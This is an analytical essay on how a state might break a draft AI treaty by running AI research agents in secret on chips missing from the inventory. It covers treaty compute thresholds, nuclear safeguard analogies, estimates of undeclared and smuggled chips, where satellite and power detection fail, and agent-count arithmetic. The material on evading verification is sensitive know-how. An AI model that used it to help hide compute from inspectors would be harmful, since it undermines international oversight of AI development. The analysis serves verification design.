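# Secret automated AI research on uncounted chips as a way to break an AI treaty

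## What an AI treaty would limit and what breakout by secret research means

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit how powerful an AI model anyone may build. No such treaty is in force. The drafts mostly rely on controlling the specialised chips that AI runs on. This requires counting millions of chips, and the count is unlikely to be complete. A state with uncounted chips could train a very large model in secret, which is the kind of cheating most drafts address. It could also attempt breakout by secret research, using existing AI models as researchers to find training methods that need less computing power, then building a powerful model on a cluster small enough for inspectors to miss. The fewer chips this takes, the more serious the gap in the treaty and the more exact the count has to be.

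### Training, inference and why treaties count chips

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it a large body of text and other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. This long first stage is called pretraining, and shorter rounds of post-training then teach the model particular skills. Inference means running the finished model to produce an output from an input, which leaves the weights unchanged. An AI agent is a model that runs inference repeatedly on one task, writing code, executing it, reading the result and choosing what to try next.

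Both activities use computation, which is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a chip. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and researchers convert other chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. Chips rarely run at full speed, so a chip-year is defined here as one H100-equivalent running for a year at half its peak speed, which delivers about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

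Treaty drafters care about training compute, measured in FLOP, because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. In the *Summary* of its verification work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for ability. Limiting ability directly would be better, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

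The proxy is imperfect mainly because algorithms improve. Better model designs, data and training procedures cut the compute that a model of a given ability needs. A model that needs F operations with today's methods needs F/G after an efficiency gain of G. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which several treaty drafts rely on, puts the historical gain at about a factor of 3 each year. A single idea can bring a larger gain. The same researchers attribute a factor of 7.2, or roughly two years of ordinary progress, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

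A treaty could try to control chips or the algorithms and data used with them, and chips are much easier to control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, urges governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects while algorithms and data are intangible. Chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

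Koopmanschap and Barten write that such an agreement would usually set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors must then watch every collection of chips above the threshold, which requires stopping misuse at monitored sites, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. In their analysis, the search for undeclared chips fails first as the threshold falls, because smaller facilities look more like other buildings and there are more buildings to check.

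### One concrete proposal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty text with commentary. All four lead authors work at MIRI. The agreement would start with the United States and China and aim for worldwide membership, and its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which the text defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its numerical limits look like this:

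| Limit in the draft | FLOP | Chip-years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold: training above it needs approval and inspectors | 10^22 | 0.6 | about 2 weeks |
| Strict Post-training Threshold: ceiling on further training of older models | 10^23 | 6 | about 5 months |
| Strict Threshold: ban on any larger training run | 10^24 | 63 | about 4 years |

The last two columns assume 10^15 FLOP per second and half of peak speed. Scher and colleagues instead give 7.3 days for the lowest line and two years for the highest, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs about twice as fast.

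The figure of 16 chips comes from the draft's other main limit, which applies to "covered clusters". A set of chips is a covered cluster if it has more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents and the chips are in the same place, share fast network links or work on a job together. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, states would have to move every covered cluster into declared, monitored facilities, and they would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. Smaller sets could stay where they are if their owners do not network them, move them between sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among several providers to splitting payments to stay under a bank reporting limit.

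These numbers are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a lower ceiling to leave a buffer against better algorithms, but the buffer shrinks quickly. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, they note, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch has to shrink at the same rate for the treaty to give the same assurance. A threshold of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. They therefore add limits on AI research to the limits on chips.

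The draft restricts inference much less. It lets people go on using existing models at monitored sites. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers have released the weights of many of these, so no treaty could prevent people from running them. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by inference alone. That judgement is now more than a year old. They also warned that a model able to substantially automate AI development could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the restrictions on hardware. Once such a model existed, a treaty would have to control inference as well, by more intrusive means.

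### The nuclear vocabulary

Much of the language in this debate comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that check whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The central term is "significant quantity", which the IAEA's glossary defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of that isotope. These planning figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the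 IAEA's advisers proposed the original detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines and expressly not as requirements.

Inspectors also want to detect a diversion before the state could turn the material into bomb components, so material that is closer to a weapon needs quicker detection. The IAEA estimates that this conversion would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material still inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors also distinguish an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once, from a protracted one, in which it takes small amounts that eventually add up to a significant quantity.

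Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The term became widely known through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The deal capped Iran's enrichment capacity and uranium stockpile so that, for at least ten years, breakout from the declared facilities would have taken at least one year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains. The deal did not explicitly mandate a year, as an earlier edition noted; the year resulted from the combined caps. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described it as at least one year's notice to the world, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, said it was meant to leave enough time for an international response. After the United States left the deal and Iran exceeded the caps, breakout time fell to "probably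 less than one week", according to a US military intelligence assessment of May 2025.

The measure covered only breakout at declared sites, although the US government long thought Iran more likely to use covert ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the same weakness in the early IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb in spite of inspections. Inspectors later gained stronger rights, and Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest versions. Secret AI research resembles a covert enrichment plant because the chips it uses are, by definition, missing from the declared stock.

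Scher and colleagues apply the term breakout to an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Breakout time runs from the start of the attempt to its success. They concede that leaving chips in existence shortens this time. If states scrapped all AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter time so that today's AI can stay in use, and they rely on monitoring to compensate.

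### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The most important similarity between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is that both require a scarce physical input. Baker observes that acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple, so inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium. They could concentrate on AI chips in the same way. Like nuclear material, chips have both peaceful and forbidden uses, and inspectors can count them and check the count against records. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because the supply chain for high-end chips is, as Baker notes, far more concentrated than the sources and processing of uranium.

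But Sastry and colleagues suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. A bomb uses up its fissile material, and the IAEA can end safeguards on material once a state has consumed it or diluted it beyond use. A chip can do one forbidden calculation after another, so the MIRI draft treats even broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. The danger depends on both the number of chips and how long they run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 63 chip-years, which could be 16 chips for four years or about 760 chips for one month. A few chips left out of the first inventory can therefore have the same effect as a protracted diversion of uranium, in which a state takes small amounts over time, but without any further theft.

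The IAEA's figures of 8 and 25 kilograms are the same in an earlier edition of the glossary, held in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The equivalent figure for compute would fall every year as algorithms improved. A violator could lower it further by using its uncounted chips for research on algorithms, a problem that nuclear accounting does not prepare inspectors for.

Detection is also harder. Chips emit no radiation that border posts could detect. Enrichment plants release uranium particles that inspectors can collect at a distance, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes monitoring electricity use as a rough substitute, which would presumably work better for large sites than for small ones.

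Algorithms and trained models are information, so they can easily be copied from one computer to another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, names the release of trained weights as a danger with no direct nuclear parallel. For knowledge, Iran offers a partial parallel. State Department officials estimated that a return to the deal's limits would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned from operating more advanced centrifuges, and inspectors cannot remove that knowledge. Similarly, a state whose agents had found a hundredfold efficiency gain would still have it after handing over every chip.

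### Two ways to cheat

The direct way to break out is a secret pretraining run at the scale of the leading laboratories. If, for illustration, a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP with the algorithms available when the treaty begins, the run needs about 6,300 chip-years, or some 12,700 H100-equivalents working for six months. The state would be applying known methods at a known scale, so it could be fairly confident of the result. The difficulty is the run's size. The chips have to exchange data constantly during training, which favours one large site with fast internal links, and a large site draws a lot of power. However, MIRI expects would-be cheaters to try spreading a run over many smaller data centres, and lists progress in such distributed training among the unsolved problems in verification.

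The indirect way is to use compute for research first. The state runs many agents on its hidden chips to propose and test improvements to training until the same dangerous model takes far less compute to train. With a hundredfold efficiency gain, a run of 10^26 FLOP shrinks to 10^24, which about 130 chips could finish in six months. If the original run takes F FLOP and the efficiency gain is G, the state uses less compute in total as long as agents and experiments together use less than F − F/G, which for a hundredfold gain is 99 percent of the original run. Research is also easier to divide among sites, since running a model takes much less bandwidth between chips than training one. But a hundredfold gain would be hard to find. At the historical rate of threefold a year, it would take a little over four years, and that rate reflects the whole field's people and chips. A covert project would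 have a small fraction of the hardware and would have to make up for it with the number, speed or quality of its agents.

The IAEA uses the term acquisition path for the sequence of steps by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, and it studies each path to decide where to look. For secret AI research, the path begins with enough chips missing from the inventory, through error or diversion. The state then needs a model good enough to do AI research, and enough of the chips to run many copies of it as agents. The agents need more chips for experiments, because ideas about training have to be tested by training models. The experiments must produce large discoveries that still work at the size of the final run, not only in small tests. The state then has to carry out the final training on the chips it has. If the agents are mediocre researchers, or have too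 few chips for experiments, the state is left with a hidden cluster and the algorithms it started with. The other parties must also fail to notice the project for as long as it lasts, which could be months or years.

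## How many chips could escape the count

A covert project can use only chips missing from the treaty's inventory, so the number of missing chips limits its size. Chips can go missing in three ways. Records can be wrong, for example because nobody knows which company bought a batch of chips or where it installed them. A state can divert chips before the treaty starts. After it starts, new chips can leak out between the factory and the monitored site. Most published estimates cover only one of these sources, and they start from different years and world totals. As a result, the gap is given as about a million chips in one place, 500,000 in another and 1.5 percent of all chips in a third.

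### The stock that inspectors would have to count

Public data on the world's AI chips are fragmentary. The fullest count comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Its first total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's later data on chip owners, which run to the end of 2025, give 20.2 million.

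Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate on the 20.2 million figure, which they describe as a number of chips. The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because Epoch elsewhere describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. The number of physical chips is different, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

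Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports that the stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to about 50 million by early October 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written earlier by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected slower growth of 2.25 times a year, which gives about 37 million. Both figures are extrapolations, so a reasonable estimate for late 2026 is 37 to 50 million.

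Growth this fast also makes the stock young. At 3.3 times a year, about 70 percent of all AI compute is less than a year old, and at 2.25 times a year about 56 percent is. This helps inspectors, because the sales records for most chips are recent. But a state preparing to cheat would not need a long head start, since most of the chips in existence at signing would have been made in the previous year.

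### Bookkeeping error

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's compute. Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller AI cloud companies, ordinary businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories and government-sponsored projects to build up domestic computing. Epoch AI notes that these government-sponsored projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of them.

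Koopmanschap and Barten reason that investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving "on the order of a million chips", or 5 percent of the stock, unaccounted for. They offer this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They show no calculation for the step from 4.5 million to one million, so it is a judgement, and the true number could be several times larger or smaller. They worked only from public information, whereas a treaty organisation could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, which Epoch cannot do. Many of the chips in the residual category would then turn out to have ordinary owners.

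However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch has also used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large AI data centres, and these sites hold only 15 percent of the 20.2 million. A fuller search would find more, because the catalogue covers only large, visible facilities. For now, the count of the other 85 percent depends on paperwork.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes several ways the paperwork can mislead. Chip companies book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles and resells servers. Installing the chips in a working data centre can then take weeks or months. Epoch's totals leave out unsold inventory. Several companies may share ownership of one data centre, and a company headquartered in one country may build in another. The ownership data do not record which country a chip is in.

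An inventory of data centres taken on a single day would miss chips that had been sold but not yet installed. If every chip took a month to get from the factory to a data centre, then at the growth rates above, 6 to 10 percent of the world's AI compute would be in transit at any moment. That is more than the whole gap in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. Inspectors could check these chips as they arrived, or the inventory could also cover warehouses, assemblers and freight.

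### Diversion before the treaty

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most direct estimate of what a state could deliberately hide. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI and move their chips into data centres that each side can audit. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimated that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal (80 percent interval). This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and acts competently, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The estimate covers chips that China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might well have suspicions.

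The group's median at publication was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.75 percent of the scenario's world stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029, which puts it in the middle of the range. It would be nearly 4 percent of the stock in late 2026. The median is not adjusted for the chance that the United States later discovers the project. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has a smaller stock of about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the total, which is still within the range.

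Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of a million is therefore close to the AI Futures median, but the two measure different things. They estimated how many chips worldwide had no owner that outsiders could identify at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated what share one determined state could set aside despite a vigilant rival, and applied it to a stock ten times larger. As shares of the world's compute, the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly seven.

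The most widely read figure, that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of chips, appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the group's interval, 1.4 percent, so it probably describes a bad case in which China hides about as much as the group thinks it plausibly could. Most of the interval is well below that.

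The essay also uses the 98.5 percent figure in two senses. In one passage, inspectors track down 98.5 percent of all existing chips. In another, the United States can be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips are in audited sites. The difference is large because China has only a small share of the world's compute. Epoch's estimates imply a share of about 9 percent at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If China hid 1.4 percent of the world's compute, it would be hiding about 15 percent of its own, and American inspectors would have located only 85 percent of Chinese chips. If it hid 1.5 percent of its own compute, that would be about 0.14 percent of the world's, near the bottom of the interval. The first reading is the right one, because the supplement gives its range as a share of world compute.

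American export controls are a rough test of whether a state could divert chips on this scale without being caught. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

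Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first method started with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of diversion had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave 700,000. The two methods should give the same answer, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer, and their rough agreement is reassuring. But the top of each estimate's interval is nine or ten times the bottom, and the detection rate used in the first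 method is mostly a guess.

Two of the known cases account for almost 90 percent of the compute in the supply-side list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The allegations are largely unproven, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing processors went to China. The Megaspeed case is still useful because a treaty inspector would face a similar problem. The import records and the physical count differ by about 50,000 processors, and an inspector could not tell from those figures alone whether the cause was diversion or an innocent error.

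Epoch's count of smuggled chips amounts to about 3 percent of the world's stock, more than twice the 1.4 percent at the top of the AI Futures range. Epoch counts every chip that reached China illegally over the period, including chips now running openly in Chinese companies' data centres, where treaty inspectors could find them. The AI Futures Project counts only chips that would stay hidden after a treaty had begun, and it assumes that the United States tracks chips much more closely than it has under export controls. Accepting 1.4 percent as a ceiling depends mainly on believing that governments would track chips that closely, and given their record so far, I would treat that ceiling as optimistic.

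### Leakage from new production

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could use known methods to keep new chips from escaping the count. Inspectors would follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. States would refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, governments could halt production altogether in the worst case. Secret factories are not a serious worry at present, since a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

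*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests two ways to track chips after they are first registered. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. Alternatively, new chips could report their rough location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. This would require less access to the sites, but the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

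Leakage could do the most damage of any source if these controls came late. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to move their larger clusters into monitored facilities. If factories kept shipping at recent rates during that time, the world's stock would grow by 31 to 48 percent. If 1 percent of those new chips leaked, the gap would grow by 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the original stock, at least as much as the secret project gets from diversion in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the controls work from the first day, the gap stops growing, and inspectors need to search only for chips that were already missing when the treaty began.

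### What a search could find

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Policing monitored sites and capturing new chips stay feasible even when less compute is enough to be dangerous, because both deal with chips that inspectors already know about.

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, yet its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so several towers beside a small building stand out. Data centres with fewer chips use the same cooling equipment as other businesses, so they are harder to spot.

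| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Labelled data centres worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 above this power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 above this power |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 above this power |

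Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10 MW limit from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open study is weak evidence. The study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but intelligence agencies with better images and more staff may be able to find smaller sites.

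Electricity records can also help find data centres, which draw a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice such a customer at 10 MW, but it could not tell from the load alone whether the customer was running AI. American cryptocurrency mines, of which the government has identified 137, have similar loads, and so do smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. At 1 MW the candidates include supermarkets and cold stores, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of candidates in the United States alone. Inspectors need the utility's cooperation to get these records, whereas they can use satellite images without anyone's permission. Using both narrows the list of suspects more than using either alone, because they rely on different evidence.

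Other methods are better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace and can photograph only the outside of a building. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, even underground, if placed near the site. Intercepting communications reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers can point to a site of any size, although a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer documents.

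All these limits apply to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate of a million missing chips is useful for judging the total stock but of little use for judging any single site, because a million H100-equivalents in one place would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Detection by power and cooling will also get harder as hardware improves, since newer chips fit the same compute into a smaller facility.

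### How the gap grows with the world's stock

If inspectors miss a fixed percentage of chips, the number they miss grows in proportion to the world's stock. The table applies the shares discussed above to three totals, the last of which the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029.

| Share missing | End of 2025 (20.2 million) | October 2026 (37 to 50 million) | Start of 2029 (200 million) |
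|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, low end of the AI Futures range | 20,000 | 37,000 to 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.25%, scenario branch | 50,000 | 90,000 to 125,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.75%, AI Futures median | 150,000 | 280,000 to 375,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4%, high end of the AI Futures range | 280,000 | 520,000 to 700,000 | 2.8 million |
| 5%, Koopmanschap and Barten's million | 1 million | 1.9 to 2.5 million | 10 million |

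Smuggling provides some evidence that the share stays roughly constant. Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, a threefold rise while the world's stock was growing at a similar rate. But two years is very little data, and the trend may not last. Part of the rise came from tighter export rules, which made smuggling more profitable, and the authorities have since broken up several large operations.

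If the share a state could divert is constant, growth of 2.25 to 3.3 times a year means that each year of delay before signing would more than double the stock it could hide. After signing, if new production is under control, the hidden stock would stay the same size while the declared stock kept growing, so the covert project would fall further behind the monitored world in compute. Its absolute capacity would not shrink, however, and absolute capacity matters for a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous model.

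Even the smallest number in the table is large by that standard. An inventory that was 99.9 percent complete at the end of 2025 would have missed 20,000 H100-equivalents, while the illustrative secret pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 12,700 for six months. If all the chips were in one building, that run would draw about 13 MW, just above the size that satellites can reliably find. Research by AI agents does not need its chips in one building, so the total number missing matters more there than the size of the largest hidden site.

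## How many AI researchers the hidden chips could run, and how good they are

The smallest hidden stock in the estimates above, 20,000 H100-equivalents, could run between about 30,000 and a million AI agents at once. The range is wide mainly because an agent that works with a lot of text at once uses much more of a chip's capacity. How much research these agents would do depends on the model they run. Current models are strong engineers and good at improving a measurable score, but they did badly in a careful independent test of open-ended research.

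### Counting agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If C is the number of H100-equivalents running agents, T is the number of tokens each of them writes per second, and v is the number of tokens per second that one agent writes, then the number of agents running at once is

N = C × T / v

The earlier essay *Counting AGIs* used a simpler version, dividing the available compute by the compute needed to run one AI. Companies have since published enough data on serving models to users that T and v can be filled in directly.

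*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reproduces figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for one day of its service, from 27 to 28 February 2025. An average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips, generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours. An H800 does about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. This gives T ≈ 1,070 tokens per second per H100-equivalent. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, or roughly 950 words a minute, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). At 21 tokens per second per agent, one H100-equivalent runs about 51 agents, and 10,000 run about 510,000.

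DeepSeek's data also include a higher figure that applies only to servers that write output. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives it as 14,800 output tokens per second for each server, or about 1,850 per chip. Using it here would be wrong because the model also had to read 608 billion tokens that day, on separate servers that handled 73,700 tokens per second each. At those speeds, the day's work needs about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, which matches the 227 that DeepSeek used.

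Others have reproduced this performance. The developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (SGLang Team, 2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip server. With DeepSeek's mix of input and output tokens, and separate servers for each, that works out to about 1,100 output tokens per second per chip.

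### What raises or lowers the count

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a newer estimate, based on serving Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 test runs of a model with the same basic design. It estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips generates about 400,000 tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In 16-bit arithmetic, such a rack equals about 180 H100s, so T is about 2,200, twice DeepSeek's figure. The estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

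Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, one H100-equivalent runs about 63 agents. However, research agents usually work with much longer inputs, which include code, results and earlier steps. The model must process its whole input before writing anything, and the compute this takes grows faster than the input's length. It then reads stored data about that input from memory for every token it writes. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips together could write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and only 0.5 billion with 128,000-token inputs. Agentic coding inputs average around 25,000 tokens.

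The table applies those proportions to the GB200 rack and assumes that every hidden chip runs agents. A project would also need chips for experiments, and if it set aside half its chips for them, it would have half as many agents.

| Serving conditions | Agents per H100-equivalent | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service, February 2025 | 51 | 510,000 | 5.1 million | 26 million |
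| Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token inputs | 63 | 630,000 | 6.3 million | 32 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000-token inputs | 19 | 190,000 | 1.9 million | 9.5 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token inputs | 1.6 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 800,000 |

The last row is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent taking many steps on one task can keep its stored notes and read only what has changed. In DeepSeek's service, 56 percent of input tokens were already stored.

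Larger models would reduce the number of agents. Both models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights at a time. Each active weight takes about two operations per token, so Kimi K2.6 needs about 64 billion FLOP per token, plus the computation for handling its context. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated 100 to 600 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5. At the top of that range, the number of agents would fall to about a ninth of the figures in the table. Prices suggest a smaller gap for the later GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of the price as profit, while Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about four times as expensive to run.

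The project could also run fewer, faster agents. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The chip would go from serving more than 200 slow agents to less than one fast one. A state in a hurry might accept this for some of its agents, because research steps often depend on earlier results, and adding more agents cannot speed those steps up.

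An inventory that counts FLOP can understate how many agents some chips can run. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has only 15 percent of the H800's computing speed. Yet LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server of eight H20s reads 16,500 and writes 5,700 tokens per second. With DeepSeek's mix of reading and writing, this comes to about 2,100 output tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, twice what DeepSeek achieved on H800s. The H20 does better because writing depends mostly on how fast a chip can move data from its memory, which FLOP does not measure. A hidden stock of H20s could therefore run about twice as many agents as its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

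### From agents to researchers

To work out how many human researchers the hidden chips could match, forecasters estimate how many tokens a model needs to do one person's daily work, then divide the number of tokens the chips can generate in a day by that estimate. Counting the agents running at once would be less accurate, because an agent may do more or less work in a day than a researcher does.

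Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, which it thought had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, close to the largest stock in the table. It estimated that those chips generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, and it estimated a person's daily output in two ways. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. Combining the two estimates, Epoch AI arrived at about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. At the same ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would supply about 150,000 digital workers, with an interval from 8,000 to 6 million.

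*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, uses the same method to estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. It divides 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the average that models wrote in research-engineering tests lasting up to eight hours. It allows for a factor of ten in either direction. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from the number of tokens each group assumed for a day's work.

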